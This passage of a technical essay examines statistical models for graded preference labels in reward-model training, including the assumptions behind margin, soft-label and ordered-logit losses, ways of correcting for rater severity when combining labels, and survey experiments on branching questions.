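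The factor of 2 comes from the choice of units. Here Δ is the change in log odds per step, and going from −k to k takes 2k steps. In Davidson's formula, Δ is the total change over the two steps from "B better" to "A better", so it is twice as large for the same pair.

Agresti's example comes from an experiment published in 1958, in which 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon on a seven-point scale. For ribbons 3 and 4, the fitted Δ is 0.61. The estimated odds in favour of ribbon 3 are 3.4 to 1 among mild preferences, 11.5 to 1 among moderate ones and 38.9 to 1 among strong ones, or probabilities of 77%, 92% and 97.5%. The second and third odds are the square and cube of the first. When Agresti let the data determine the spacing of the grades, the odds became 8.1, 12.4 and 25.9, but the fit was no better. The cumulative logistic model also fitted about as well and ranked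 the ribbons in the same order, so these data give little reason to prefer either model.

Both models make the chance of a tie depend only on the gap Δ. But Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, found that in 19,453 tournament chess games, draws were more common between stronger players for a given rating difference. If raters similarly find two excellent answers harder to separate than two poor ones, their ties will contain information about quality that is treated as chance in a model based only on Δ.

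Both models also keep Bradley–Terry's single scale of quality. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, with ties split equally, A must beat C at least 60% of the time. Fang and colleagues note that no set of scores can reproduce a cycle like rock–paper–scissors, and grading the strength of each preference doesn't change that.

### Why the sequential model fits badly

A sequential model gives different results depending on which end of the scale it starts from. With grades of quality, the two ends mean different things, so there can be a reason to start from one of them. In a graded comparison, the choice is arbitrary because the ends differ only in which response was labeled A.

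In a sequential model with three outcomes, the rater first decides whether A is at least as good as B and, if so, whether A is better. With thresholds of −0.5 and −0.43, two equally good responses each win 38% of the time. But if A's underlying quality is 1 unit higher, A wins 66% of the time and ties 16%, while if B's is 1 unit higher, B wins only 62% of the time and ties 24%. This difference reverses if the rater starts at the other end of the scale, by deciding whether A is better. A developer could therefore get different rewards from the same labels by changing which end comes first.

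Better thresholds can't remove the problem. For the swap to make no difference, the probability that A wins at Δ must equal the probability that B wins at −Δ:

$$\sigma(\Delta - \delta_1)\,\sigma(\Delta - \delta_2) = \sigma(\Delta + \delta_1) \quad \text{for every } \Delta$$

When Δ is far below zero, each logistic term shrinks like e^Δ. The left side multiplies two such terms, so it shrinks like e^(2Δ), but the right side has only one. The Gumbel version, which is equivalent to a cumulative model, also fails because its noise is asymmetric.

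### Direction first, strength second

The steps can instead start in the middle and move outward. The rater picks a response, then decides whether it is more than slightly better, and so on. Let s be 1 if the rater picks A and −1 if the rater picks B. Then

$$P(s) = \sigma(s\Delta), \quad P(\text{strength} > k \mid \text{strength} \ge k,\, s) = \sigma(s\Delta - \eta_k)$$

where η is the threshold for each step in strength. Swapping the responses reverses both s and Δ, so sΔ, the lead of the chosen response, stays the same and the model is symmetric. This is a simple item response tree. With two strengths, η = 1 and Δ = 1, the probabilities are 0.37 for "A much better", 0.37 for "A slightly better", 0.24 for "B slightly better" and 0.03 for "B much better". A tie option would need an earlier question, whether there is any difference, with an answer that depends only on the size of Δ.

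Meta's interface for *Llama 2* collected answers in this order, so a developer could train on such data with one binary loss for the choice and one for each step in strength.

The tree has a testable implication. A rater who picks the worse response has a negative sΔ, so that rater should seldom call the choice "much better". How seldom depends on the model. Suppose 73% of raters pick the better response and half of them call it much better. Leaving ties out, the models then imply the following for the other 27%:

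| Model | Share of them who say "much better" |
|---|---|
| Tree, strength depends on the chosen response's lead | 12% |
| Cumulative | 27% |
| Adjacent-categories | 33% |
| Tree, strength depends only on the size of the gap | 50% |

The last figure would also result if strength reflected only a rater's habits. A low share would therefore be evidence that strength carries information about the reward, but only the exact size of the share could be evidence for the tree over the older models.

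In nine of the ten ribbon pairs, one ribbon had more supporters than the other. Counts from the table in Agresti's paper show that 28% of the 178 judgements for the more popular ribbon were "strong", compared with 26% of the 53 judgements for the less popular one. The fitted adjacent-categories model implies 31% and 18%. Fifty-three judgements are too few to reject the model, but the observed percentages may be close because a secretary who prefers an unpopular ribbon simply has different taste, and so has no reason to prefer it only weakly. The model's implication that minority preferences are less often strong should hold where those preferences are mistakes about a shared standard, such as accuracy, but may well fail for humour or tone.

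### What the loss functions assume

The losses now in use can be interpreted in terms of these models. From here on, A is the response the rater chose, so Δ is the chosen response's lead and k is positive. The table shows the value of each loss for a "slightly better" label (k = 1) at leads of 1 and 4, using the five-grade example with thresholds at ±0.5 and ±2.

| Loss | Formula | Δ = 1 | Δ = 4 |
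|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | −log σ(Δ) | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Margin (m₁ = 0.5) | −log σ(Δ − mₖ) | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Scaled (w₁ = 1) | −wₖ log σ(Δ) | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Soft label (p₁ = 0.65) | −pₖ log σ(Δ) − (1 − pₖ) log σ(−Δ) | 0.66 | 1.42 |
| Ordered logit | −log[σ(Δ − τₖ) − σ(Δ − τₖ₊₁)] | 1.04 | 2.41 |
| All-threshold | −log σ(±(Δ − τ)), added over every threshold | 1.04 | 2.17 |

The rows can be compared by whether the loss rises or falls, but not by its size. A lead of 4 is too large for "slightly better", so the loss should rise, but it does so only in the bottom three rows.

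**Margin.** Meta experimented with margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for its four strengths, according to Afsharrad and colleagues. σ(Δ − mₖ) is the probability that the perceived lead exceeds mₖ. In the cumulative model, this is the probability of a single split, "strength k or more", which includes every stronger grade. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, make this point about their own margin losses and call them surrogates for an ordinal likelihood. They add that the probabilities of the two directions sum to less than 1 when the margin is positive. With a margin of 0.5 and Δ = 1, those probabilities are 0.62 and 0.18, and the remaining 0.20 belongs to ties. Because the loss has no upper boundary on the lead for each grade, a "slightly better" label can never reduce a gap that is too large.

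Khorasani and colleagues also ask which units the margin should be in, because some prompts produce noisier judgements than others. If q is the noise on a prompt, a margin in reward units gives σ((Δ − m)/q), and a margin in units of noise gives σ(Δ/q − m). With Δ = 2, m = 1 and q = 2, the results are 0.62 and 0.50. Choosing between them requires deciding whether "much better" means a larger difference or a more certain one.

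**Scaled.** Multiplying the loss by w is the same as raising σ(Δ) to the power w. A "much better" label with a weight of 3 then counts as three independent raters who all chose A. For a given strength the probabilities of the two directions should add up to 1, but these powers don't. Dividing by their sum gives

$$\frac{\sigma(\Delta)^w}{\sigma(\Delta)^w + \sigma(-\Delta)^w} = \sigma(w\Delta)$$

which is the adjacent-categories result, with the factor of 2 absorbed into the units of reward. Under that model, then, strength belongs inside the logistic function.

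With w = 3 and Δ = 1, the outside version has a loss of 0.94 and a gradient of magnitude 0.81, so training keeps widening a gap that already has the right sign. The inside version has a loss of 0.05 and a gradient of 0.14. At Δ = −1, where the rewards are in the wrong order, the inside version has the stronger gradient, 2.86 against 2.19. An outside weight doesn't change the best gap for a group of similar pairs that share a grade. If 95% of "much better" labels favour A, the best gap is 2.94 whatever the weight. With a weight of 3 inside, it is 0.98, because under that model even a modest gap implies reliable strong labels.

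The loss −log σ(kΔ), which puts the strength k inside the sigmoid, is only part of the adjacent-categories likelihood. The full likelihood multiplies the probability of the direction, given strength k, by the probability that the rater uses strength k in either direction. For strong grades, this second factor rises with the size of the gap Δ between the two responses. A developer who trains on −log σ(kΔ) alone therefore leaves out evidence about how large the gap is.

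**Soft label.** This loss is smallest when σ(Δ) = pₖ, so each grade sets a target for the gap. Labels of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 correspond to gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. This assumes that a grade fixes the share of people who would prefer the response, which is true if raters follow the instructions that Liu and colleagues propose, but is otherwise a guess. *WebGPT*'s 50% label for ties is better grounded, because its loss, log(e^(Δ/2) + e^(−Δ/2)), is Davidson's loss for a tie with ν left out of the sum and a constant removed.

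**Ordered logit** is the exact likelihood of the cumulative model, and Afsharrad and colleagues fit its thresholds together with the rewards. It assumes that one noisy impression determines both which response a rater prefers and how strongly. For the highest grade, "much better", the upper threshold is infinite, so the formula reduces to a margin loss whose margin is the lower threshold. Under this model, a margin loss is wrong for every weaker grade.

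The **all-threshold** loss adds up one binary loss for each split, as if the rater had answered all of them independently. In the example, the five consistent sets of answers have a total probability of 0.75 at Δ = 1. The remaining 0.25 belongs to contradictory sets, such as "much better" without "slightly better". Discarding these and rescaling the rest, as in Andrich's thought experiment about independent judges, would turn the all-threshold loss into an adjacent-categories likelihood.

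The loss can also be defended under the cumulative model. Each split, taken alone, has exactly the probability that its term assigns to it, so with enough data the loss should still recover the right gaps and thresholds, even though it treats one judgement as four pieces of evidence. Anyone implementing it should check the signs, because Afsharrad and colleagues' sign rule, as printed, puts positive labels one interval lower than their own ordered-logit formula does. The figures in the table follow the formula.

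### Why rewards and thresholds can grow without limit

Afsharrad and colleagues prove that the ordered-logit and all-threshold losses do not always have a finite best solution. Suppose every reward gap in the training data lies between the thresholds for its label. Multiplying all rewards and thresholds by the same number above 1 keeps each gap between its thresholds but moves it further from them. Because the noise stays the same size, the loss falls toward zero as the multiplier grows.

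When Δ = 1 and the thresholds are 0.5 and 2, the probability of a "slightly better" label is 0.35. Doubling Δ and both thresholds raises it to 0.61, and multiplying them by ten raises it to 0.99. This scaling represents more consistent raters, with no change in the responses.

The same thing happens in the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, where a player who wins every match gets an infinite strength estimate, as Cattelan notes. Statisticians deal with this by penalising the likelihood or, as Glickman does, by adding a prior distribution for strength.

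Contradictory labels can prevent the runaway, because the loss on a misplaced gap grows roughly in proportion to the multiplier. But this only works if the contradictions occur on pairs the network can't tell apart. Khorasani and colleagues count 22,756 prompts in their HelpSteer3 training data, of which 22,112 have only one distinct pair of responses. A large enough network could fit nearly all of those pairs separately.

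As a remedy, Afsharrad and colleagues penalize the squared thresholds, which they say guarantees a finite solution. The penalty stops the thresholds from growing, and this limits the reward gaps for middling grades, which have a threshold on each side. But "much better" has no upper threshold, so if the network can widen the gaps for pairs with that grade without disturbing the others, the loss keeps falling even with every threshold fixed. A full guarantee needs some limit on the rewards too, such as a penalty on their size. In practice, stopping training early also keeps the rewards finite.

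### When symmetric thresholds are justified

Afsharrad and colleagues also prove that if swapping the responses leaves the probabilities unchanged, the thresholds of an ordered-logit model must be symmetric around zero. "A much better" has probability σ(Δ − τ), where τ is the highest threshold. After the swap, "B much better" has probability σ(Δ + τ′), where τ′ is the lowest threshold. These are equal for every Δ only if τ′ = −τ, and the same reasoning then applies to the next pair of thresholds inward.

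The theorem assumes that raters treat the two positions alike, which has to be checked against data. If they favour the response they read first, the symmetry fails in a simple way. *BTLLasso* (Schauberger and Tutz, 2017) models the German football league with five outcomes, from a home win by at least two goals to an away win by at least two, and adds one constant for home advantage. The constant moves every threshold by the same amount, so the thresholds are symmetric around a new centre. With a constant of 0.3, the first of two equal responses would win 57% of comparisons when ties are not allowed. The constant adds one parameter to the symmetric model, whereas allowing full asymmetry with six grades adds three.

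Randomising the order of the responses balances position bias across pairs but doesn't remove it from individual judgements. Half the judgements shift one way and half the other, which adds noise to the labels. Developers who record which response came first can estimate the shift and subtract it.

Afsharrad and colleagues support the asymmetric version by suggesting that people may be more cautious about strong praise than about strong criticism, and they mention loss aversion and negativity bias. This argument is weak for an ordinary pair, since "A is much better" and "B is much worse" are the same grade. The symmetric version also usually did better in their own benchmark tests. The argument is stronger when one response has a special role, as when Shopee compared new responses with a fixed reference answer. A rater might well require a larger difference in quality to call a new response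 much better than the reference than to call it much worse.

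## How each model would combine the labels of several raters

Developers often collect several grades for a response and reduce them to one number before training. Suppose two raters grade responses from 0 to 3. Response A gets a 3 and a 0, and response B gets two 1s. A's average is 1.5 and B's is 1, so A looks better. But the grades are only ordered categories, and the numbers 0, 2, 2.5 and 3 would preserve their order just as well. With those numbers, A still averages 1.5 but B averages 2, so B looks better.

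### What averages and votes assume

Averaging requires the assumption that the numbers chosen for the grades reflect real distances between them. Majority voting avoids this assumption because it ignores even the order of the grades. If five raters give 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3, the most common grade is 0, although three of the five graded the response higher.

Taking a majority vote on each split uses the order of the grades but doesn't require giving them numerical values. Three of the five raters say "at least 1" and only two say "at least 2", so the result is 1, which is the median. The results can't contradict each other, since everyone who says "at least 2" also says "at least 1". But a 3–2 vote counts the same as a 5–0 vote, and an even number of raters can tie. A's two raters disagree on all three splits, so voting gives A no definite grade.

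All of these methods count every rater equally. In *Regularized Minimax Conditional Entropy for Crowdsourcing*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2015) criticize majority voting for assuming that all raters are equally good. *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty* (2024) also attributes equal-weight voting to this assumption. The standard alternative for yes/no labels, which Dawid and Skene proposed in 1979, estimates two accuracy rates for each rater: how often they say yes when the true answer is yes, and how often they say no when it is no.

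### What each model does with the grades

Model-based estimation looks for the quality θ that makes the observed grades most probable. With thresholds of −1, 0 and 1.5 for both raters, the logistic models give these estimates:

| Model | A (3 and 0) | B (1 and 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Adjacent-categories | 0.12 | −0.61 |
| Cumulative | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| Sequential, counting up from 0 | 1.21 | −0.50 |
| Sequential, counting down from 3 | −0.87 | −0.71 |

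The first three rows favour A and the last favours B, whatever thresholds the two raters share. If steps are counted up from 0, a 3 records three passed steps and a 0 only one failed step, so the rater who gave the 3 has more influence on the estimate. If they are counted down from 3, the 0 records three steps, so the rater who gave it has more influence.

Under the adjacent-categories model, a developer can add up the grades, because the total is a sufficient statistic. The whole numbers 0 to 3 are the right scores even if the thresholds are unevenly spaced. *Stochastic ordering using the latent trait and the sum score* (Hemker, Sijtsma and colleagues, 1997) also discusses a more general version in which some steps respond more strongly to the trait than others. The scores 0, 2, 2.5 and 3 would be right if the first step responded four times as strongly as each of the other two. Choosing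 scores therefore means assuming how strongly raters' decisions at each step respond to the trait, and a large enough set of ratings can test that assumption.

Totals are comparable when all raters have the same thresholds, or when the same raters grade every response, since the raters then judge each response against the same set of thresholds. If thresholds differ and different raters grade different responses, neither totals nor averages are reliably comparable.

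The cumulative model lets a developer pool the answers to each split. Suppose 100 raters grade a response with θ = 1 and another 100 grade one with θ = 0. On average, 88, 73 and 38 raters pass the first response at the three splits, and 73, 50 and 18 pass the second. The difference in log odds is 1 at every split, apart from rounding. If real data gave a difference of 2 at one split and 0.3 at another, the model would be wrong. The three estimates are not independent, because they come from the same raters.

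Adding up grades can mislead under the cumulative model, because a higher total can be evidence of lower quality. Hemker and colleagues constructed an example for test items that works equally well for raters. One rater has thresholds of −0.04, 0 and 0.04 and so almost always gives a 0 or a 3. The other has thresholds of −0.71, 0.66 and 4.60. A total of 3 usually means that the first rater gave a 3 and the second a 0, a combination that is most probable at a quality of about −0.3. A total of 2 usually means that the first gave a 0 and the second a 2, which is most probable at about 0.3. If quality has a standard normal distribution, 54% of responses with a total of 2 are above average, compared with 46% of those with a total of 3.

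Hemker and colleagues acknowledge that their counterexamples use extreme parameters, and advise checking the ordering in each fitted model. *A note on stochastic ordering of the latent trait* (Ark and Bergsma, 2010) shows that a broad class of models has a weaker form of the ordering. With this ordering, responses whose totals are above any cut-off are better as a group than those below it, even if two neighbouring totals are in the wrong order.

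Under the sequential model, a rater who stops early provides no evidence about later steps. If ten raters give six 0s, two 1s, a 2 and a 3, all ten provide evidence about the first step, four about the second and two about the third. The raters who reach later steps also tend to be more lenient. Suppose half the raters pass a response at each step with a probability of 0.9 and the other half with a probability of 0.5. Then 70% of raters pass the first step, but 76% of those who reach the second step pass it. An analyst who assumed identical raters would wrongly conclude that the second step was easier to pass.

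### Strict and lenient raters

The diner whose threshold for "hot" is 5 would call a curry at 5.5 hot, while the friend whose threshold is 7 would call a curry at 6.5 medium. If each tastes only that one curry, their labels rank the milder curry as the hotter one.

A rating model can allow for this by giving each rater their own thresholds. The simplest way is to add one number, the rater's severity, to a common set of thresholds. In the cumulative model with thresholds of −1, 0 and 1.5, a strict rater with a severity of 1 gives an average grade of 1.41 to responses with θ = 1. A lenient rater with a severity of −1 gives a higher average grade, 1.99, to worse responses with θ = 0.

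More labels of the same kind don't help separate the explanations, because the formula uses only quality minus severity, which here is 0 for the strict rater's responses and 1 for the lenient rater's. Two equally strict raters would produce the same grades if the second rater's responses were better. To separate the explanations, both raters have to grade some of the same responses, or the analyst needs outside information about the raters or the responses.

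Assigning responses to raters at random turns severity from a systematic bias into noise, which averages out when many raters grade each response but not when only one does. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, study the one-rater case with two items randomly assigned to two reviewers, one each. They assume only that each reviewer gives higher scores to better items, on a scale that may be distorted in any way. They prove that no deterministic rule for choosing the better item can beat a coin flip in every case.

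A rule that itself involves chance can, however, be right more than half the time. It usually chooses the item with the higher score, and the wider the gap between the scores, the more likely it is to do so. Suppose one reviewer reports items' true values, 0.4 and 0.2, while a more generous reviewer adds 0.5. If the generous reviewer gets the better item, it scores 0.9 and the other scores 0.2. If the generous reviewer gets the worse item, it scores 0.7 and the better one scores 0.4. The gap is larger when the better item has the higher score. With one of the weightings that Wang and Shah suggest, the rule is right 54.5% of the time.

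That is a small gain, and Wang and Shah argue more broadly that real differences between reviewers are often too complicated for a simple shift to correct. They quote John Langford, a programme chair of the machine learning conference ICML in 2012, who tried adjusting for reviewers and found it "significantly harmful". One reason they give is that each reviewer grades too few items for anyone to estimate the adjustment well.

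Severity matters less in graded comparisons, because the same rater sees both responses and a general tendency to mark harshly cancels out of the choice between A and B. It can still affect preference strength, since some raters say "much better" far more readily than others. Raters can also differ in how closely their grades follow what they are grading. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) measures this for safety violations. When it compares a rater with the crowd, it excludes that rater's own labels from the crowd's.

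### How much overlap is enough

*Calibration with confidence* (2015) considers panels, such as those that judge grant proposals, in which no assessor can judge every object. It uses a graph that links two assessors whenever they have judged the same object. If the graph has separate pieces, the analyst can compare the assessors' severity within each piece but not between pieces.

For ten raters and 100 responses, the minimum is 109 labels: one for each response, plus nine second labels that link the raters. With so few labels, some comparisons between raters can be imprecise. If the raters form a chain in which each neighbouring pair shares one response, comparing the two ends means adding up nine noisy comparisons, and the standard error is three times that of a single link. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* describes a medical examination whose marks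 were connected as a whole, although two of its sittings taken alone fell into 19 separate groups.

Raters can be compared if they are connected, and the number of responses they share determines how precise the comparison is. In the logistic cumulative model, a rater's perception of quality has a noise variance of about 3.3. If two raters share n responses and have no other links, the standard error of their difference in severity is about √(6.6/n), which is 0.5 with 25 shared responses and 0.26 with 100. The actual errors are somewhat larger because grades are coarser than perceptions. Twenty-five shared responses would easily reveal the difference of 2 in the earlier example, but not a difference of 0.3. Uto (2020), in *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*, also emphasises that the accuracy of linking depends heavily on how many raters and tasks the tests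 have in common.

If every threshold can vary by rater, the raters need more responses in common, because some of those responses must fall near each threshold. A rater who never gives a 3 to a shared response provides little evidence of what a 3 means to them.

Reward models loosen the requirement somewhat because they predict quality from text, so two raters who grade similar responses are partly linked even if they never grade the same one. This works only if the developer assigns each kind of prompt to a mix of raters. If strict raters get all the coding prompts and lenient raters get all the poetry, the reward model can learn to score code lower because its raters were stricter.

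### Tests on crowd labels

Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2013), in *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data*, compared methods for combining ordered labels. They used ratings of how relevant web pages were to search queries and took experts' ratings as the truth. One method turns a five-point rating into four yes/no answers, one per split, and estimates Dawid and Skene's two accuracy rates for every rater at every split. Like the all-threshold loss, it treats the four answers as independent.

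On data from the search company Yandex, with about four ratings per page, the split method did worse than the plain average. Its mean squared error was 0.91, against 0.70 for the average, and its correlation with the experts was 0.644, against 0.664. On a second dataset, which had three grades and 762 raters, the split method had a higher correlation than the average (0.422 against 0.359) but also a higher squared error.

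Lakshminarayanan and Teh's method is a cumulative model that estimates each rater's precision and allows for raters who answer at random. Its best version had the lowest squared error on both datasets, but on the Yandex data the method's correlation was at most 0.668, barely higher than that from averaging the ratings. The method's advantage grew when the researchers added fake random ratings, which made the average, the median and the majority vote much less accurate. They used the same fixed, evenly spaced thresholds for every rater, because estimating them separately for each rater could have put the quality estimates on a different scale from the ratings.

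Zhou and colleagues also use splits. For every split, they count how often a rater's label and the true label fall on the same side or on opposite sides, and they constrain their model to reproduce these counts. They tested it on three sets of ordered labels, along with an adjacent-categories method. The mean squared errors were:

| Labels | Majority vote | Adjacent-categories method | Split method |
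|---|---|---|---|
| Prices of household goods | 1.605 | 1.504 | 1.466 |
| Ages of people in photographs | 0.730 | 0.696 | 0.794 |
| Relevance of web pages | 0.930 | 0.481 | 0.384 |

On prices and web pages, the split method had the lowest error of all the methods tested, but on ages it did worse than majority voting. The adjacent-categories method had lower error than majority voting every time. However, majority voting is a weak baseline on this measure. In Lakshminarayanan and Teh's data, it did much worse than the plain average, which Zhou and colleagues did not test.

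The price data also show a limit of any correction for severity. The students who guessed the prices all tended to guess too low. Comparing raters with each other can show who rates lower than the rest, but not an error they all share.

### Labels as shares of a population

Liu and colleagues avoid thresholds by giving each label a fixed meaning. Every label has a value between 0 and 1, and their one assumption is that its expected value equals the share of people who prefer the response:

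$$E[Z] = P(A \text{ preferred to } B)$$

where Z is the value of the label that a randomly chosen rater gives. This assumption is the reason for their proposed instruction that "slightly better" means 75% support. If it is true, a developer can average labels from different raters, or train on them one at a time with the soft-label loss, without modelling the raters at all.

Their existence theorem shows that the assumption is logically consistent. If the true share p lies between two available labels, a and b, raters can satisfy the assumption by choosing b with probability (p − a)/(b − a) and a otherwise. For example, if the labels are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and the true share is 0.8, 80% of raters could choose 0.75 and 20% could choose 1. The theorem also shows that every valid pattern of labels is a mixture of these two-label patterns.

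Finer labels can have the same average as yes/no labels but a lower variance. For a share of 80%, the variance is 0.16 for yes/no labels, 0.06 for labels of either 0.5 or 1, and 0.01 for labels of either 0.75 or 1. One label of the last kind would give as precise an estimate of the share as 16 yes/no labels.

Liu and colleagues' general proof starts from the fact that flipping a biased coin can turn a fine label into a yes/no label, so a 0.75 becomes a yes three times in four. The yes/no label has the same expected value but contains extra randomness from the coin. Because the loss is linear in the label, the expected loss is the same with either kind. The finer labels, however, give an equal or lower Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit pure noise and is used to bound overfitting.

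The guarantee applies when any valid graded labels are compared with yes/no labels. It doesn't always apply when five grades are compared with three, because raters who have five options but use only the two extremes are in effect giving yes/no labels.

The theorem shows that suitable labels could exist, but not that raters would produce them. Liu and colleagues' training experiments don't test this, because they simulated the labels from another reward model in the way the theorem specifies. Their main argument that people would satisfy the assumption is Francis Galton's 1907 report of a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average of 787 guesses was one pound off. But a guess at a weight can be too high or too low, whereas when everyone prefers A, the share preferring A is 1 and any error must be downward.

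Liu and colleagues also object that threshold models such as Rao and Kupper's need extra parameters that someone has to tune. Afsharrad and colleagues address this by estimating the thresholds from the data. Fixed label values also have to be chosen, since "slightly better" means 75% in the proposed instruction but 80% in the five-level labels used in the experiments.

### Mild agreement and strong disagreement

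The assumption is hardest to defend when the strength of raters' preferences doesn't match how much they agree. Suppose everyone finds A slightly better than B, perhaps because A is the same answer without a typo. If raters use the words in their ordinary sense, they all say "slightly better" and the average label is 0.75, even though 100% of them prefer A.

Now suppose 55% of people find A much better because they like its humour, and the other 45% find B slightly better. On the five-label scale, everyone in the first group gives a label of 1 and everyone in the second gives 0.25. The average label is 0.66, although only 55% of people prefer A. The average is therefore too high here, whereas it was too low in the first case.

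Both errors would disappear if raters followed the proposed instruction. In the first case, they would all have to choose the strongest label for a trivial difference. In the second, they could satisfy the assumption if 80% said "same" and 20% said "slightly better", which would hide the majority's strong feelings. The labels would then accurately show how many people prefer A, but not how much they prefer it.

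The ordinary cumulative model doesn't handle these cases well either, because it derives both agreement and strength from the same gap. With thresholds at ±0.5 and ±2, a pair on which 99% of raters lean towards A has a gap of 4.6, and the model predicts that 93% will call A much better. It can produce a mild preference that everyone shares only if the noise is smaller for that pair. For example, with a gap of 1 and a quarter of the usual noise, 98% lean towards A, 86% say "slightly better" and only 2% say "much better". To fit the case of the humorous response, the model needs at least two groups of raters with different gaps.

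A developer who wants to predict which response a random user would choose needs to know what share of users prefer each one, and can estimate this from the directions of the labels alone. Avoiding responses that a large minority strongly dislikes also requires the strengths of the labels. The developer then has to keep the individual labels, because an average of 0.75 could come from four raters who all said "slightly better" or from three who said "better" and one who said "worse".

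## Experiments on asking for a grade in steps

Survey researchers have tested stepwise grading, which they call branching, since the 1970s. Respondents first give the direction of their opinion, such as approve, disapprove or neither, and then give its strength in a follow-up question. Meta's raters answered in the same order for *Llama 2*.

The case for branching draws on a 1975 paper by Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon, who found that people judge more accurately when they break a complex task into simpler ones. For example, someone can better estimate how long a drive will take by estimating the time for each road and adding up the times. But those times are separate quantities, and the errors in them partly cancel in the total. The direction and strength of an opinion may both come from a single impression, and asking about them separately would then help less.

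### The early evidence for branching

*The Impact of Verbal Labeling of Response Alternatives and Branching…* (Krosnick and Berent, 1990) reports four experiments on political opinions. Each person answered the same questions twice, one to three months apart, and reliability was measured as the percentage of answers that were identical both times. Some people, chosen at random, placed themselves on a seven-point scale with words only at the two ends. Others answered branched questions in which every option had a verbal label.

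| Participants | Method | One step, ends labelled | Branched, fully labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 residents of Columbus, Ohio | Telephone | 38.5% | 61.9% |
| 490 people from a national sample | Telephone | 44.3% | 56.6% |
| 77 students | Written questionnaire | 45.9% | 63.3% |
| About 70 students | Face to face, with answer cards | 58.9% | 68.0% |

In the Columbus experiment, the branched format improved consistency most among people with moderate opinions. Of those who first placed themselves one point from the middle, 12.8% repeated their answer in the one-step format and 46.7% in the branched format. At the ends of the scale, the figures were 62.2% and 76.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

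The two formats differ in both labels and steps, so the table can't show which made the difference. Only the last experiment separated them, by having a third group of students answer in one step with every option labelled. 57.8% of that group's answers were identical, about the same as with labels only at the ends. Krosnick and Berent concluded that the steps were responsible and recommended branching "whenever possible".

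That conclusion depends on 36 students in one group and 35 in the other. The test statistic was 3.85, just above the 3.84 required for significance at the 5% level, and it is that high only if each student's five answers are counted as independent observations. If students who are consistent on one question tend to be consistent on the others, the uncertainty is larger and the result is no longer significant. Reliability rose by 21 points for social programmes and 17 for party identification, but fell by 4 points for US involvement in Central America.

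### How many levels, and what to do with the middle

Malhotra, Krosnick and Thomas (2009), in *Optimal Design of Branching Questions to Measure Bipolar Constructs*, treated the advantage of branching as established and studied how best to branch. They used four American surveys: a web survey with 881 people in the experiment, telephone surveys of 675 and 614 people, and face-to-face interviews with 1,980. Everyone first chose one of two sides or a midpoint. Those who chose a side then said how strongly they held their view, and those who chose the midpoint said whether they leaned toward either side. The two 2006 surveys randomly assigned people who chose a side to see either two or three levels of strength.

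To measure validity, Malhotra and colleagues checked how well the answers predicted answers to related questions, such as how many dollars the government should spend on the military. They put all the answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and compared regression slopes. The table shows how much the average slope changed with each refinement.

| Survey | Two levels of strength | Third level | Splitting the midpoint |
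|---|---|---|---|
| Web, 2006 | +0.020 | +0.018 | −0.008 |
| Telephone, 2006 | +0.035 | +0.062 | −0.024 |
| Telephone, 1989 | +0.051 | not tested | −0.011 |
| Face to face, 1990 | +0.027 | not tested | −0.010 |

Every gain from adding levels of strength was statistically significant. For example, approval of President Bush predicted desired military spending with a slope of 0.206 when people gave only a direction. Two levels of strength made that relationship 9.5% stronger, and three made it 18.1% stronger. Splitting the midpoint never helped, and in the 2006 telephone survey it did significant harm. It also slowed the web survey, where people took 56.6 seconds to finish three topics with that follow-up and 48.3 seconds without it.

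Part of the rise in slope is arithmetic. The slope compares all approvers with all disapprovers when the top answer is "approve", but more extreme groups, which naturally differ more, when it is "approve strongly". Malhotra and colleagues report similar results for the share of variance explained, which doesn't have this problem.

None of this tests branching itself. The baseline is the first question alone, which has three possible answers, so the gains show only that seven grades contain more information than three. A single question with seven options might have done just as well. Malhotra and colleagues say they did not examine that comparison, and they rely on Krosnick and Berent for it.

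The finding about the midpoint suggests that people with a slight leaning chose a side straight away, so those who chose the midpoint mostly belonged there. If raters comparing two responses behave the same way, a developer gains nothing by asking those who answer "about the same" which response they lean towards. But Malhotra and colleagues limit their advice to opinions about a single object. Their counterexample is party identification in the United States, which depends on attitudes to two parties. Independents who lean towards a party vote almost exactly like its weak supporters, so asking independents which way they lean helps show how they vote. A comparison of two responses also involves two objects, and raters can say "about the same" because both are excellent or because both are useless.

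### Trials that found no clear gain

Later experiments compared branched and unbranched questions directly. *A comparison of branched versus unbranched rating scales* (2015) reports one from Understanding Society, a large British household survey that tests new methods on a separate panel of about 1,500 households. Half the respondents got branched questions about political efficacy (whether people feel they can influence politics) and neighbourhood cohesion, and half got unbranched versions of the same questions (Burton, Budd and colleagues, 2012, *Understanding Society Innovation Panel Wave 4*). The branched questions took longer and drew more extreme answers, without a clear advantage in reliability or validity. An earlier conference paper on the same panel, *Do branched rating scales have better test-retest reliability than unbranched scales?* (2013), called the evidence for branching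 "quite meagre".

*Satisfied With Your Satisfaction Scale?* (Sedley, 2022) reports a Google experiment on product satisfaction surveys. The experiment randomly assigned respondents to one of four survey designs and compared their answers with their behaviour. One design used an ordinary five-point scale from dissatisfied to satisfied. Another, a branching design, asked for the direction first and then for the intensity, from "not at all" to "extremely". The branching design allowed more distinct answers but predicted behaviour no better than the ordinary scale, and Sedley advises against it because it needs two questions instead of one. Every option in every design had a verbal label, so the presence of labels can't have favoured either design.

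A web survey experiment by Suzer Gurtekin of the University of Michigan also found no change in validity or reliability when respondents reached the middle option through a branch, but the branched form reduced signs that people were answering with little effort.

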